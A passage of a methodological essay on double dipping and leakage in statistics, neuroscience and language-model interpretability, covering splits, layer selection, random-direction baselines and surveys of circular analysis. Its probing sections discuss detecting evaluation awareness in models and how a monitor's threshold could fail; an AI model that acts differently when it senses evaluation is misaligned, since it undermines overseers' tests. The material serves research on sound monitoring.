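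A difference-of-means direction makes two groups look as different as possible, so testing it on the same data produces false positives. Some analyses instead estimate whatever makes the groups look most similar. Suppose a researcher suspects that evaluation prompts are only a blend of coding questions, exam questions and role-play. The researcher estimates the proportions that bring the blend closest to the evaluation prompts, then tests whether a difference remains. Using the same prompts for both steps should make the test reject too rarely, because the estimated proportions also fit the noise.

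Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied tests of this kind. A credal set is the set of all mixtures of a few given distributions. Their specification test checks whether one distribution belongs to such a set, and their plausibility test checks whether two sets share a mixture. They simulated mixtures of three normal distributions in ten dimensions, used a permutation test at the 5 per cent level and repeated each setting 500 times.

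Using all the data for both estimation and testing usually made the tests too cautious, as expected, and reduced their power. In the plausibility test, though, it gave a type I error rate that rose above 5 per cent as the samples grew. Chau and colleagues could not work out the behaviour in theory, because the estimated proportions and the test samples depend on each other. They advise against reusing the data, since a researcher can't know in advance whether the test will reject too rarely or too often.

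An equal split also failed, rejecting a true null 14 per cent of the time in one run of the plausibility test. The held-out samples were independent of the estimated proportions, but those proportions were slightly wrong. The two blends therefore differed a little, and a test with as many samples as the estimation step could detect the difference. The same problem arises with the projected null, where a correct conclusion about û can be wrong about u.

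The remedy is to use most of the data for estimation. Chau and colleagues prove that the error in the test statistic shrinks with √(nₜ/nₑ), where nₜ is the number of test samples and nₑ the number used for estimation, so the error persists at any fixed ratio. They recommend nₜ = nₑ^(3/4). With 3,000 samples per distribution, that leaves about 370 for testing. A slightly more aggressive rule, nₜ = nₑ^(2/3), leaves about 200 and lowered the error rate from 14 per cent to 4. Ratios that shrink more slowly are valid in theory but may need very large samples. With nₜ = nₑ^(0.9), the error rate showed no sign of approaching 5 per cent even at 7,500 samples.

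In these simulations, collecting more data did not always help. Song and colleagues reduced the harm by adding training data that they did not test on. But longer series made the clustering test worse, and larger samples did not fix the equal split, because in both cases the test became more sensitive as the estimate improved. The harm depends on the size of the estimation error relative to the standard error of the test. Reusing data is most harmful when the signal is weak and the estimation sample is small.

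### Where the simulated noise differs from real noise

Most of these simulations draw independent observations from the distribution that the methods assume. Good coverage then confirms the mathematics and the code, but not that the assumptions hold for real data.

Chau and colleagues ran experiments on simulated data and on images of handwritten digits. They used a pretrained network to turn each image into a vector of 512 numbers, which makes the image experiment the closest of theirs to the running case. One competing test, which reuses the estimation samples, was very conservative on the simulated data but failed to control the type I error rate at all in the specification test on the image vectors.

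Neufeld and colleagues' single-cell application shows how hard it is to check calibration on real data. Besides thinning and fission, they ran the full conditional method on the blood cell data. The method requires normally distributed data, and gene counts are not normal, but its p-values on cells of a single type were still reasonably close to uniform. They had left out the 1,000 most variable genes, in case those reflected subtypes. The method performed much worse after slight changes to this setup.

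On the mixture of two cell types, all the methods recovered the types almost perfectly. Poisson thinning found 714 genes with p below 0.01, and the conditional method found 686. Thinning may have found more because it has higher power, or because it left the two parts of the data dependent and so produced false positives. Neufeld and colleagues suspect false positives but could not verify this, because nobody knows which genes truly differ between the types.

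*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) develops a conditional test for whether an input feature differs between clusters found in a network's representation. The method varies the data along a single line and finds the stretches where the network and k-means would return the same clusters. The p-value comes from a normal distribution restricted to those stretches. In synthetic experiments, this test controlled the type I error rate, while the ordinary test did not. It requires normal noise with a known covariance and a network trained on independent data. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* reports a trade-off between error control and power when the covariance is estimated.

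A held-out set also doesn't help if the labelled items are unrepresentative. When Song and colleagues made expensive locations two, five or ten times as likely to be labelled, every method gave biased estimates, including ordinary regression on the labelled data. A researcher who labels only the prompts that look most like evaluations would have the same problem in both parts of a split.

The simulations also use few dimensions. The tree and cluster examples have 20 variables and 200 observations, and the credal tests have ten dimensions and much larger samples. The running case has 4,096 dimensions and 100 prompts per group. There, the ordinary interval along an estimated direction would almost never contain the true gap under the global null, which is a more severe error than the coverage of about 36 per cent in the tree example.

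## Experiments on language models: splits, layer choice and controls

The simulations drew independent observations. Researchers who probe language models rarely have them, because they write prompts in pairs, families and templates. In the experiments below, they nearly always score a probe on held-out items, but these items are sometimes related to the ones used to fit the probe. Researchers can also conclude more from a valid held-out score than it supports.

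### Near copies on both sides of the split

Language models sometimes answer from memory when the passage they are given contradicts it. The NQ-Swap dataset creates such conflicts by replacing the correct answer in a passage with another of the same type. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell passages with a conflict from passages without one. Every example comes in both versions, so the dataset consists of near copies with opposite labels. When Yen split the rows at random, held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far worse than guessing. A group split, which keeps both versions of an example on the same side, gave 0.56 at that layer and about 0.88 at the best layer.

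Accuracy fell below chance because a random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set. The probe learns the label of the first version and wrongly gives it to the second because the two look almost the same.

This effect can be strong for a difference-of-means direction. Suppose there are 100 pairs of prompts in 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, with almost identical activations within each pair, and 80 prompts of each kind are assigned to the training set at random. About 64 pairs will have both members in the training set, and their activations nearly cancel in the difference between the averages. The other 32 training prompts, 16 of each kind, almost entirely determine ŵ. Each has its partner in the test set and shifts that partner's score by about 11 standard deviations towards the wrong group. The remaining eight test prompts get random scores,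 so the accuracy is about 10 per cent. With a group split, whatever the two members of a training pair share cancels, so ŵ depends only on how they differ.

A small balanced dataset can cause the same problem without matched pairs. One experiment used 1,500 statements about cities, some true and some false, and 1,500 negated statements. Probes were trained on LLaMA-2-13B's 5,120-dimensional activations for a random 80 per cent of each set, and some held-out accuracies were below 50 per cent. Suppose ten statements concern India, five true and five false, and two of them go into the test set. If both are false, the training set has five true statements about India and three false ones. A probe that learns to associate India with "true" then gets both test statements wrong. Averaged over all such splits, a probe that predicts the majority label among the training statements about India is right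 only 28 per cent of the time. Balancing true and false statements across the whole split does not help, because the imbalance arises within each country. Negated statements make the problem worse because each is nearly identical to an original statement but has the opposite label. In a repeat with 10,000 independently generated inputs, accuracies were no longer far below 50 per cent.

Near copies with the same label inflate accuracy instead, as in the fibromyalgia scans. This is harder to notice because a high score does not look like a mistake.

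Sometimes a group split barely changes a probe's measured performance. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, inserted a wrong answer into an earlier step, and trained probes to tell corrupted contexts from clean ones. Each problem appeared once clean and twice corrupted, so ordinary cross-validation could put versions of the same problem in both the training and test sets. Across five model configurations, the AUROC was 0.991 to 0.997 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.992 to 0.998 when all versions of a problem stayed in the same fold. It changed by at most 0.003 in any configuration and rose slightly in four of the five.

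The labels help explain this result. A clean test item can have two corrupted siblings in the training set, which push its score the wrong way. A corrupted test item can have one sibling of each kind, and their effects roughly cancel. The random split was therefore more likely to lower the AUROC than to raise it. It had no visible effect, presumably because the corruption changes the activations much more consistently than the content of a problem does. At layer 8 of Yen's model, by contrast, the label had only a weak effect on the activations, so the shared content determined the predictions.

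Goel and colleagues generated all 500 problems from 12 templates, so holding out a problem still leaves other problems from its template in the training set, although they say that their grouped folds also keep templates apart. In a stronger test, they trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on a fifth. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every kind of error in every model, so the probe does not depend on features specific to one error type. They would have to hold out whole templates to find out whether it works on new kinds of problem.

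### Separation along a vector's own training data

Several studies report that steering works better when the activations for the two kinds of answer lie further apart along the steering vector, the direction that researchers add to the activations. That separation is in-sample if the researchers projected the same activations they used to estimate the vector.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a large one later. For each set, the researchers took 250 questions, appended either the answer that shows the behaviour or the one that does not, and averaged the differences between the resulting activations of Llama 2 7B Chat. They then projected activations onto this average vector and measured the standardised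 separation between the two kinds of answer. The main text does not specify whether these were the same activations used to build the vector. Braun's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, defines the separation over the training set, so it is in-sample. The separation measures of Bhattarai and Alhanai are also in-sample.

As in that study, Braun and colleagues measured steerability on held-out questions, so double dipping did not create its correlation with separation. A researcher may use any function of the training data, even an inflated one, to predict a held-out outcome. However, calculating the separation in-sample exaggerates it.

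For most of Braun's datasets the exaggeration is probably small. In the thesis, a vector built from 150 pairs usually has a cosine above 0.95 with the vector built from all 500 available pairs. Noise in the vectors lowers this cosine, so we can use it to estimate how noisy they are. For a dataset exactly at 0.95, the in-sample separation with 250 pairs would be about 10 per cent larger than the held-out separation. The exaggeration would be greater for datasets whose vectors converge slowly, which are generally the ones that are hard to steer. A held-out calculation would therefore probably widen the contrast between easy and hard datasets.

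The thesis also trained two classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, on 500 activations of each kind and projected the same activations onto the directions they learned. Along the discriminant direction, the two groups were fully separated even in a dataset that is hard to steer. By Cover's count, such separation is always possible with 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. Discriminant analysis must also invert a covariance matrix that has no inverse with so few points, so the size of the separation depends on how the software handles the missing inverse. That may be one reason the size did not correlate significantly with the separation along the steering vector.

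Both studies also measure the average cosine between each pair's difference vector and the steering vector. This measure has an in-sample bias too, because the steering vector is the average of those same differences. If the differences were pure noise, the cosine would average about 1/√n, or 0.06 for 250 pairs. The thesis also plots cosines between difference vectors from two separate pairs, which would average zero in that case.

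Measuring the separation on held-out data would need a third set of questions. Each of Braun's datasets has 1,000 questions, with 250 used to build the vector and 500 to measure steerability, so the remaining 250 could be projected onto the finished vector. The formula for the separation would also have to change, because it takes the absolute value of the difference between the group means. On new data this difference can be negative, and the absolute value would make that reversal look like separation.

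Bhattarai and Alhanai treat each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. These observations are not independent because neighbouring layers are very similar, so a bootstrap that resamples them one at a time would give intervals that are too narrow. They report an interval of 0.65 to 0.74 for the correlation in Llama 3.1 8B. The rank correlation across all six models was still 0.56 after they removed each dataset's average, so differences between datasets do not fully explain the correlation.

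### Choosing the layer

Yen tested whether a probe trained on NQ-Swap would detect a related failure in fact-checking software, where a language model often splits a passage into separate claims before they are verified. Yen altered a year in short biographies and told the model to correct any mistakes as it split them into claims. The model restored the true year from memory in 108 claims and copied the altered year in 62. The probe was not trained on any of these claims, so the training and test data were separate.

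The AUROC for telling restored years from copied ones depended heavily on the layer. It was 0.63 at layer 20, 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer. The usual rule is to pick the layer with the best held-out accuracy on the original task. That rule would have missed layer 28, because accuracy on NQ-Swap was higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82). Picking layer 28 for its AUROC on the new claims would have meant choosing the layer and reporting 0.98 on the same test data.

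In the earlier calculation, choosing the best of 32 uninformative layers gave a modest bias because each layer's accuracy varied by only about 0.05 around chance. On Yen's claims, even a random direction often scores far from 0.5, so choosing the best layer can produce a much larger bias. If a researcher compared each of 21 independent layers with the 97.5th percentile of random directions, at least one would exceed it by chance 41 per cent of the time. Yen withdrew an earlier claim about how large a model must be for the probe to transfer because it rested on a single layer.

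*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports the AUROC of the best layer, which is above 0.7 in all six models. With 100 test prompts of each kind, the AUROC of an uninformative layer has a standard deviation of about 0.04 from sampling error. The best of 50 such layers would reach about 0.59, so choosing the layer does not explain the result, though it probably raises the reported AUROC somewhat.

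### Sign and threshold

Contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced, trains a probe without labels. The researcher turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and the probe gives each a probability of being true. Training minimises

min(p₀, p₁)² + (p₀ + p₁ − 1)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two probabilities. The first term rewards confidence and the second rewards probabilities that add up to 1. A probe that is always right and one that is always wrong have the same loss, so the training cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". The original evaluation swapped all the predictions whenever accuracy fell below 50 per cent, which takes one bit of information from the test labels.

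*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* tested untrained probes with random weights under this rule. On some easy datasets they averaged 75 per cent accuracy. Since a random direction and its opposite are equally likely, random probes would average 50 per cent without the swap, so an average of 75 with it means that they were typically 25 points above or below 50. If the activations contained nothing relevant, the swap would raise the average only to about 54 per cent with 100 test items and 51 per cent with 1,000. Most of the excess over 50 per cent therefore arises because the answer is so prominent in the activations that arbitrary directions pick it up. One of the method's developers agreed that random probes are a better baseline than 50 per cent, but pointed out that going from 75 to 95 per cent cuts the errors to a fifth.

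They disagreed more about held-out data. The post found that the loss on test items was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that always answers 0.4. A figure in the original paper showed well-behaved probabilities, but for the training items. The developer replied that the distinction between training and test items matters little for an unsupervised method, because researchers can add any items they care about to the training data. This is a fair defence of the accuracy results, because training never uses the labels and so cannot fit them. Similarly, computing principal components without labels does not invalidate a comparison of labelled groups. The defence does not work for the loss, because training minimises the loss on those same items.

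Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the sign on separate data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts, which tell the model that it is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. It sets the threshold on ordinary conversations and two benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and then tests on a third, MASK. For one model, Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC on MASK was about 0.3 at the middle layers when the score was averaged over all tokens. The direction separated the groups, but with the opposite sign from the other two benchmarks. If the researchers had chosen the sign on MASK, they would have reported an AUROC of about 0.7 and hidden that a monitor with this threshold would fail.

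### Random directions and shuffled labels

A random direction shows what AUROC a researcher would get from a direction with no connection to the question. The spread of AUROCs over many random directions matters more than their average, which is 0.5 for any data because the AUROCs of a direction and its opposite always add up to 1.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, ten random directions per layer had AUROCs close to 0.5 in every model, well below the estimated direction's 0.7. The AUROCs varied far more in Yen's data, where 95 per cent of random directions at layer 28 had an AUROC between 0.09 and 0.91 for telling restored years from copied ones. Yen suspects, but has not tested, that high-variance directions separate these small groups. If a few directions contain most of the variance, nearly every random direction mostly measures position along them, so any difference between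 the groups along those few directions will show up with a random sign.

The table compares the NQ-Swap probe with the 97.5th percentile of random directions at some of the layers.

| Layer | NQ-Swap probe AUROC | 97.5th percentile of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The probe beat the random directions only at layer 28, and this result depends on how Yen drew them. With directions spread evenly over the space, the p-value at layer 28 was 0.02 after correction for 21 layers. When the directions followed the covariance of the claims' activations, it was 0.15. The probe did not meet the criterion Yen had set before running these controls, which was that it had to beat the random directions at half the layers or more to support the claim of a shared mechanism.

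A permutation test on the same claims, which shuffled the labels and took the maximum over layers, gave p = 0.0005, the smallest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. The two results are compatible because the permutation test shows only that the restored and copied claims differ along the probe's direction at some layer. Many arbitrary directions also separate the claims, so the test does not show that the probe's direction is special. When Yen regenerated the claims five times, the AUROC of 0.98 was stable, with a standard deviation of 0.004. This is not evidence of a shared mechanism either, since the AUROC of any fixed direction changes little across similar datasets.

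Yen also trained 100 probes on shuffled NQ-Swap labels. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/101, and multiplying it by the number of layers, 21, gives 0.21, so no single layer could have passed at the 0.05 level. Passing would have required at least 419 shuffles.

Two further comparisons showed that the contrast was easy to detect. Probes trained directly on the claims reached 0.96 to 1.00 at every layer, even when the claims differed only in which of two versions of a biography they came from. A separate model that only checked whether a claim contradicted its source reached 0.998.

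Random directions can also serve as a baseline for a correlation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* correlates each prompt's score along the evaluation direction with how strongly the model's output mentions being tested, as judged by another model. The highest correlation over all layers was 0.19. In four of the six models, the evaluation direction's highest correlation was lower than that of random directions. The comparison is fair because both maxima are taken over layers.

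None of these controls can identify what a direction represents. A direction that only tracks the format of MASK questions would also beat random directions. Matched pairs help, because the two versions share everything except the inserted difference. Held-out accuracy also does not show that the model uses the information. The probes of Goel and colleagues detected corrupted contexts almost perfectly, but the same probe scores predicted whether the corruption would produce a wrong final answer at about chance level, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53.

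### Randomly initialised networks

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Without correcting for the number of voxels tested, they found voxels that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an equivalent result for the language model BERT. The researchers replaced all of BERT's trained weights with random ones, ran 300 film reviews from the IMDb dataset through it, and averaged the activations over each text. They then correlated each principal component at each layer with whether the review was positive, and several correlations had p below 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment with cross-validated accuracy above chance.

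Only the first analysis contains the kind of statistical error shown in the salmon study. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and do not expect these correlations to remain significant after it. The probe's accuracy is a valid held-out result. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average of a text's activations retains some information about which words it contains, and words such as "terrible" predict sentiment. It would be a mistake to conclude from this accuracy that the network had learned to represent sentiment. A held-out split does not prevent this mistake, because the accuracy would persist on new reviews.

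The proposed remedy works like a refitting permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The researcher randomly reinitialises the model's weights many times and repeats the whole analysis, including training the probe, on each random network. The p-value depends on how many random networks do at least as well as the trained one.

Shuffled-label and random-weight controls test different null hypotheses. Shuffling the labels removes any relation between the texts and the labels, whereas randomizing the weights keeps that relation but removes what the network learned in training.

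The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks and ten-fold cross-validation. For sentiment, they probed the trained BERT on 1,000 sentences. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks, although the later layers came closer to doing so. For parts of speech, tested on 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m. Here the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, to separate what the embeddings already contained from what the later layers added. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network, whereas the trained layers raised it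 slightly, and the difference was highly significant by the final layers.

One random network in 20 would still pass a test against fully reinitialised networks at the 5 per cent level, although according to the paper no dead-salmon artefacts can remain after such a test. The test also uses the same sentences for every network, so its p-value reflects variation between random networks, not between samples of text. A conclusion about new sentences still needs an interval from held-out items.

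Random rotations of the activations cannot serve as a null for a difference-of-means direction or a ridge-penalised probe, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists them as a low-compute alternative to reinitialising a large model. If the researcher rotates all the activations and refits, every prompt gets exactly the same score as before, so every null result ties with the real one and p is 1. Rotations are informative for claims about individual neurons, which depend on the coordinate axes. Reinitialising some of the layers or shuffling the labels avoids these ties without retraining the model, and 20 draws are enough to reach p below 0.05.

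The researchers answer several objections, including that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. They reply that many recent improvements, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. Another objection is that a network implements one particular algorithm, which careful work will eventually find. They do not reject this, but argue that the evidence must then be able to single out that algorithm, and often several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation does not always settle which is right. In their example, a network computes its output through two identical pathways, either of which is sufficient, so two equally simple explanations remain.

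A third objection is that an explanation only has to be useful. The researchers largely agree, but point out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce spurious findings if it has no null and no estimate of uncertainty. They accept that their proposal does not cover some work, such as exploratory studies that generate hypotheses without testing them.

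## Surveys and re-analyses: how common the error is

Researchers have counted double dipping in published work mainly in neuroscience, and related errors in fields that use machine learning to answer scientific questions. Many of the counts come to about half of the papers examined. Researchers sampled different papers and defined errors differently, so the counts cannot be averaged into one rate.

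### Brain-imaging papers of 2008

Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined all 134 studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) that five prestigious journals published in 2008. They looked for papers that selected part of the data, such as the voxels that respond more to one picture than to another, and then computed from it a statistic that depended on the selection even under the null hypothesis. They found at least one such analysis in 57 papers (42 per cent). Another 20 papers (14 per cent) described their methods too briefly to judge. They did not check supplementary materials, so the count may be too low.

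They counted any paper with at least one circular analysis, even if its main claim rested on other results, and they could not measure how large each distortion was. They therefore did not conclude that 42 per cent of the papers were wrong.

In one of their simulations, the error did only moderate harm. A simulated brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, correcting properly for the number of voxels, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The selection found the right region but included some voxels at its edge because their noise happened to favour A. Although the true difference between A and B was zero, the comparison was significant at the 5 per cent level in 20 of 100 simulations. This false positive rate is four times what it should be, but far below the near-certain false positive from testing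 a difference-of-means direction in thousands of dimensions. A paper with either error would add one to the count, regardless of the error's severity.

### Correlations that looked too high

*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) begins with a limit on how high correlations between brain activity and personality traits should be. Measurement error weakens correlations, so even if the two were perfectly related, the expected correlation would be only the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With optimistic reliabilities of 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI, the limit is about 0.74, and many published correlations were higher.

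Vul and colleagues used a keyword search to find 55 articles with 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait. The methods sections seldom explained how the researchers had chosen the voxels, so Vul and colleagues emailed the 55 teams, and 53 replied. Of these, 28 (53 per cent) had correlated every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels whose correlation exceeded a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

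One of their examples is a study of jealousy. In men, activity in the insula had a correlation of 0.88 with how jealous they said they would be, compared with −0.03 in women. In part of the temporal lobe, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers reported this contrast as highly significant, but they had picked the insula voxel for its correlation in men and the temporal voxel for its correlation in women. This selection inflated only the two high correlations, so random data could have produced the same pattern.

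Several of the criticised researchers objected. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager argued that these studies made their statistical inference in a single, valid step, by testing every voxel in the brain and correcting for multiple comparisons. On this view, the correlations and scatterplots only described regions that had already passed the test. Nichols and Poline, in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”* (2009), called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and thought it cast unfair suspicion on sound methods.

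In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”* (2009), Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected whole-brain test is valid, and pointed out that no commentator denied that the selected correlations were inflated. The remaining dispute was about how researchers had used those correlations. For example, a 2005 paper that Lieberman co-wrote reported that activity in one brain region explained 74 per cent of the variance in a behavioural measure, while a questionnaire explained 16 per cent. Only the 74 per cent figure came from selected voxels, so the comparison was biased in favour of the brain region. This example supports Vul and colleagues, because a number that only describes a significance test cannot be used to rank two predictors.

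The two sides also disagreed about the size of the inflation. Lieberman and colleagues compared the survey's average non-independent correlation with its average independent one and estimated the bias at about 0.12. Vul and colleagues rejected this method because the independent correlations are inflated too, since journals mostly publish significant ones, and because the bias in any one study depends on its noise and true effect, which nobody knows. They also reported that 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from non-independent analyses.

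Yarkoni (2009) thought that the inflation could be much larger than Vul and colleagues had suggested, because the samples were small. With 20 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to reach p < 0.005 in a two-sided test. If the true correlation is 0.4, every significant estimate is too high by at least half, even if the researcher tests only one region. Vul and colleagues found that smaller studies in their sample reported larger correlations, whether or not the analysis was independent. Separating selection from testing therefore removes only part of the exaggeration in a literature of small studies.

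### Two narrower counts in neuroscience

Wilson and Schneck (2020), in *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, reviewed 86 imaging studies of how the brain reorganises after a stroke damages language. They focused on three other problems, including poor correction for multiple comparisons. But they also name eight studies that defined regions in one group of participants and then compared groups within those regions, and two that defined regions using the same data they compared.

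Defining a region in one group can bias a comparison between groups. If researchers choose the voxels where healthy participants respond most strongly, the healthy average includes the noise that helped those voxels qualify, and the patients' average does not. The patients will appear to respond more weakly even if the groups are equal. Weaker activation of left-hemisphere language regions in patients is one of the few findings that Wilson and Schneck consider well supported. Eight studies are too few to account for that finding, but their bias could push results in the same direction.

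Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, reports that 56 per cent of the studies he evaluated, from ten journals over five years, contained a circular analysis. From what he calls a rough extrapolation, he estimates that more than 3,000 studies were affected in a decade. His 56 per cent is not comparable with the figure from Kriegeskorte and colleagues because he counted a different error. In what he calls circular analysis of knowledge, researchers test a new idea against a null model that leaves out known facts, and the idea passes because it restates those facts.

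Rubinov's toy example is a simulated brain network with a "controllable core", a set of regions that are easy to activate. The network scored 3.02, against 2.72 for a null model that kept each region's number of connections but ignored the network's known clusters (p < 0.01). Adding the clusters to the null model raised its score to 3.00, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.36). Testing on held-out data would not have revealed this problem, because the core would also appear in new data from the same kind of network. The same problem arises when a researcher uses guessing as the only baseline for the probe that predicted sentiment from a randomly initialised BERT.

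### Leakage in science that uses machine learning

Double dipping is one form of data leakage, in which information that should be unavailable reaches a model or its evaluation. Other forms include near copies of the same example in both the training and test data, and input features that give away the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected earlier reviews in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* and counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

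These totals are not rates, because some reviews on the list examined a defined set of papers while others only report errors in particular papers. The table gives some of the reviews that examined a defined set.

| Field and year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers affected | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical epidemiology, 2019 | 71 | 48 (68%) | Features selected on training and test data together |
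| Genomics, 2022 | 41 | 23 (56%) | Features selected on training and test data together |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 (53%) | No split, or preprocessing on all the data |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 (15%) | Related items in training and test data |
| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 (19%) | Training on data from after the test period |
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 (91%) | Features that give away the answer, among others |

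Twenty of the reviews give both the number of papers examined and the number with problems. Together they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 per cent. The clinical epidemiology and genomics reviews are the most relevant here because they found features selected on all the data before splitting, the same error that Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated with random numbers.

The 55 per cent could be too high for science as a whole, since reviewers may look where they already suspect problems. The total of 648 is surely too low, and Kapoor and Narayanan write in their AI Snake Oil newsletter post *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that they suspect it is a vast underestimate. They point out that most of the fields on the list are medical, probably because medical researchers put more effort into checking published work.

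In a more recent survey, *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) searched journals with an impact factor of at least 15 for studies that used cross-validation to compare prediction models. Of the 210 studies that clearly described a test on fold results, 204 (97 per cent) wrongly treated the folds as independent. The share was about the same regardless of the journal's policies on rigour and whether the researchers had shared their data and code.

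Counting every cross-validation fold as new evidence invalidates the usual cross-fitted test, though it is not double dipping in the strict sense. In simulations on four real datasets, Zeng and colleagues found that the common tests falsely declared one model better than another about 19 per cent of the time with one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77 per cent of the time with 30 rounds.

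### How far results shrink

A survey can show how often researchers use a flawed method. Checking whether a particular finding still holds requires re-analysing its data with estimation and testing kept separate, and few people have done this.

When Vul and colleagues wrote their reply, they knew of one such re-analysis of a brain–behaviour correlation, by Poldrack and Mumford. Cross-validation across scanning runs reduced the selected correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56, and the share of variance explained from 66 to 31 per cent. *Network connectivity predicts language processing in healthy adults* compares two versions of an analysis that predicts people's language performance from brain scans. It reports that choosing the predictive connections on all participants, outside the cross-validation, made the correlations about three times too high.

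*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* reports a Liverpool laboratory's re-analysis of its own decade of experiments on a brain response to symmetrical patterns. The researchers had been free to choose electrodes after seeing the data, so they recomputed everything with three fixed sets of electrodes. The response itself was robust, with between 169 and 177 of its 249 averaged measurements significant whichever electrodes they used. Differences in the response between experimental conditions were less robust. Of 40 such differences, 38 were significant with the original electrodes but only 33, 35 and 29 with the three fixed sets.

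Some of the lost results may be real effects. The average response in the 16-electrode set, which left 29 results, was about 40 per cent weaker than in the original choice, so that set probably diluted true differences as well. The laboratory also estimates that 15 of the 40 tests had less than 80 per cent power. These figures describe one group's practice, and researchers willing to publish such an audit may be more careful than most.

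*Reply to: Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* compares published correlations from studies that predict behaviour from brain scans with what such models usually achieve on new data. Most of the published correlations lie between 0.25 and 0.9, which resembles how such models perform on the data used to fit them, although cross-validation is supposed to be standard in the field. The article attributes this to several causes, including publication bias and misuse of cross-validation. It also describes a competition in which cross-validated scores kept rising the longer researchers worked on the data, while the models with the best of those scores did worse on unseen data.

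Correcting the error sometimes eliminates the reported finding. Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed four political science papers which claimed that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression does. One paper filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two others reused its dataset, and the fourth included stand-ins for the outcome among the predictors. After correction, the complex models were not substantively better in any of the four. According to Princeton University's page, a reader could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

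In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the inflation directly by running a correct and a deliberately flawed version of the same cross-validation on 2,047 public datasets. Fitting preprocessing steps, such as scaling, to all the data changed the AUROC by 0.005 or less on average, which agrees with the theory for steps that ignore the labels. Choosing among models by their test scores raised the AUROC by 0.040, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. The inflation from seeds had disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows.

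Roth's datasets typically had about 1,900 rows and 18 features, whereas a researcher with 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions has about 20 features per row. Selecting features on all the data had a negligible effect in most of Roth's datasets, but it added 0.018 on average in those with more than one feature for every ten rows. The running case has far more features per row than that, so these averages are a poor guide to the size of the error there.

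### Probes, steering vectors and text embeddings

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often double dipping occurs in interpretability research or in studies that compare groups of texts by their embeddings.

The nearest figure concerns contamination, where a model has already seen the test items in its training text. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) examined 177 software engineering papers that use language models and found that 58 (33 per cent) discuss contamination as a threat to their results. The share rose from 19 per cent of the 2023 papers to 42 per cent of the 2025 papers. These shares measure only awareness of the problem, because a paper's results may or may not be contaminated whether or not it discusses contamination.

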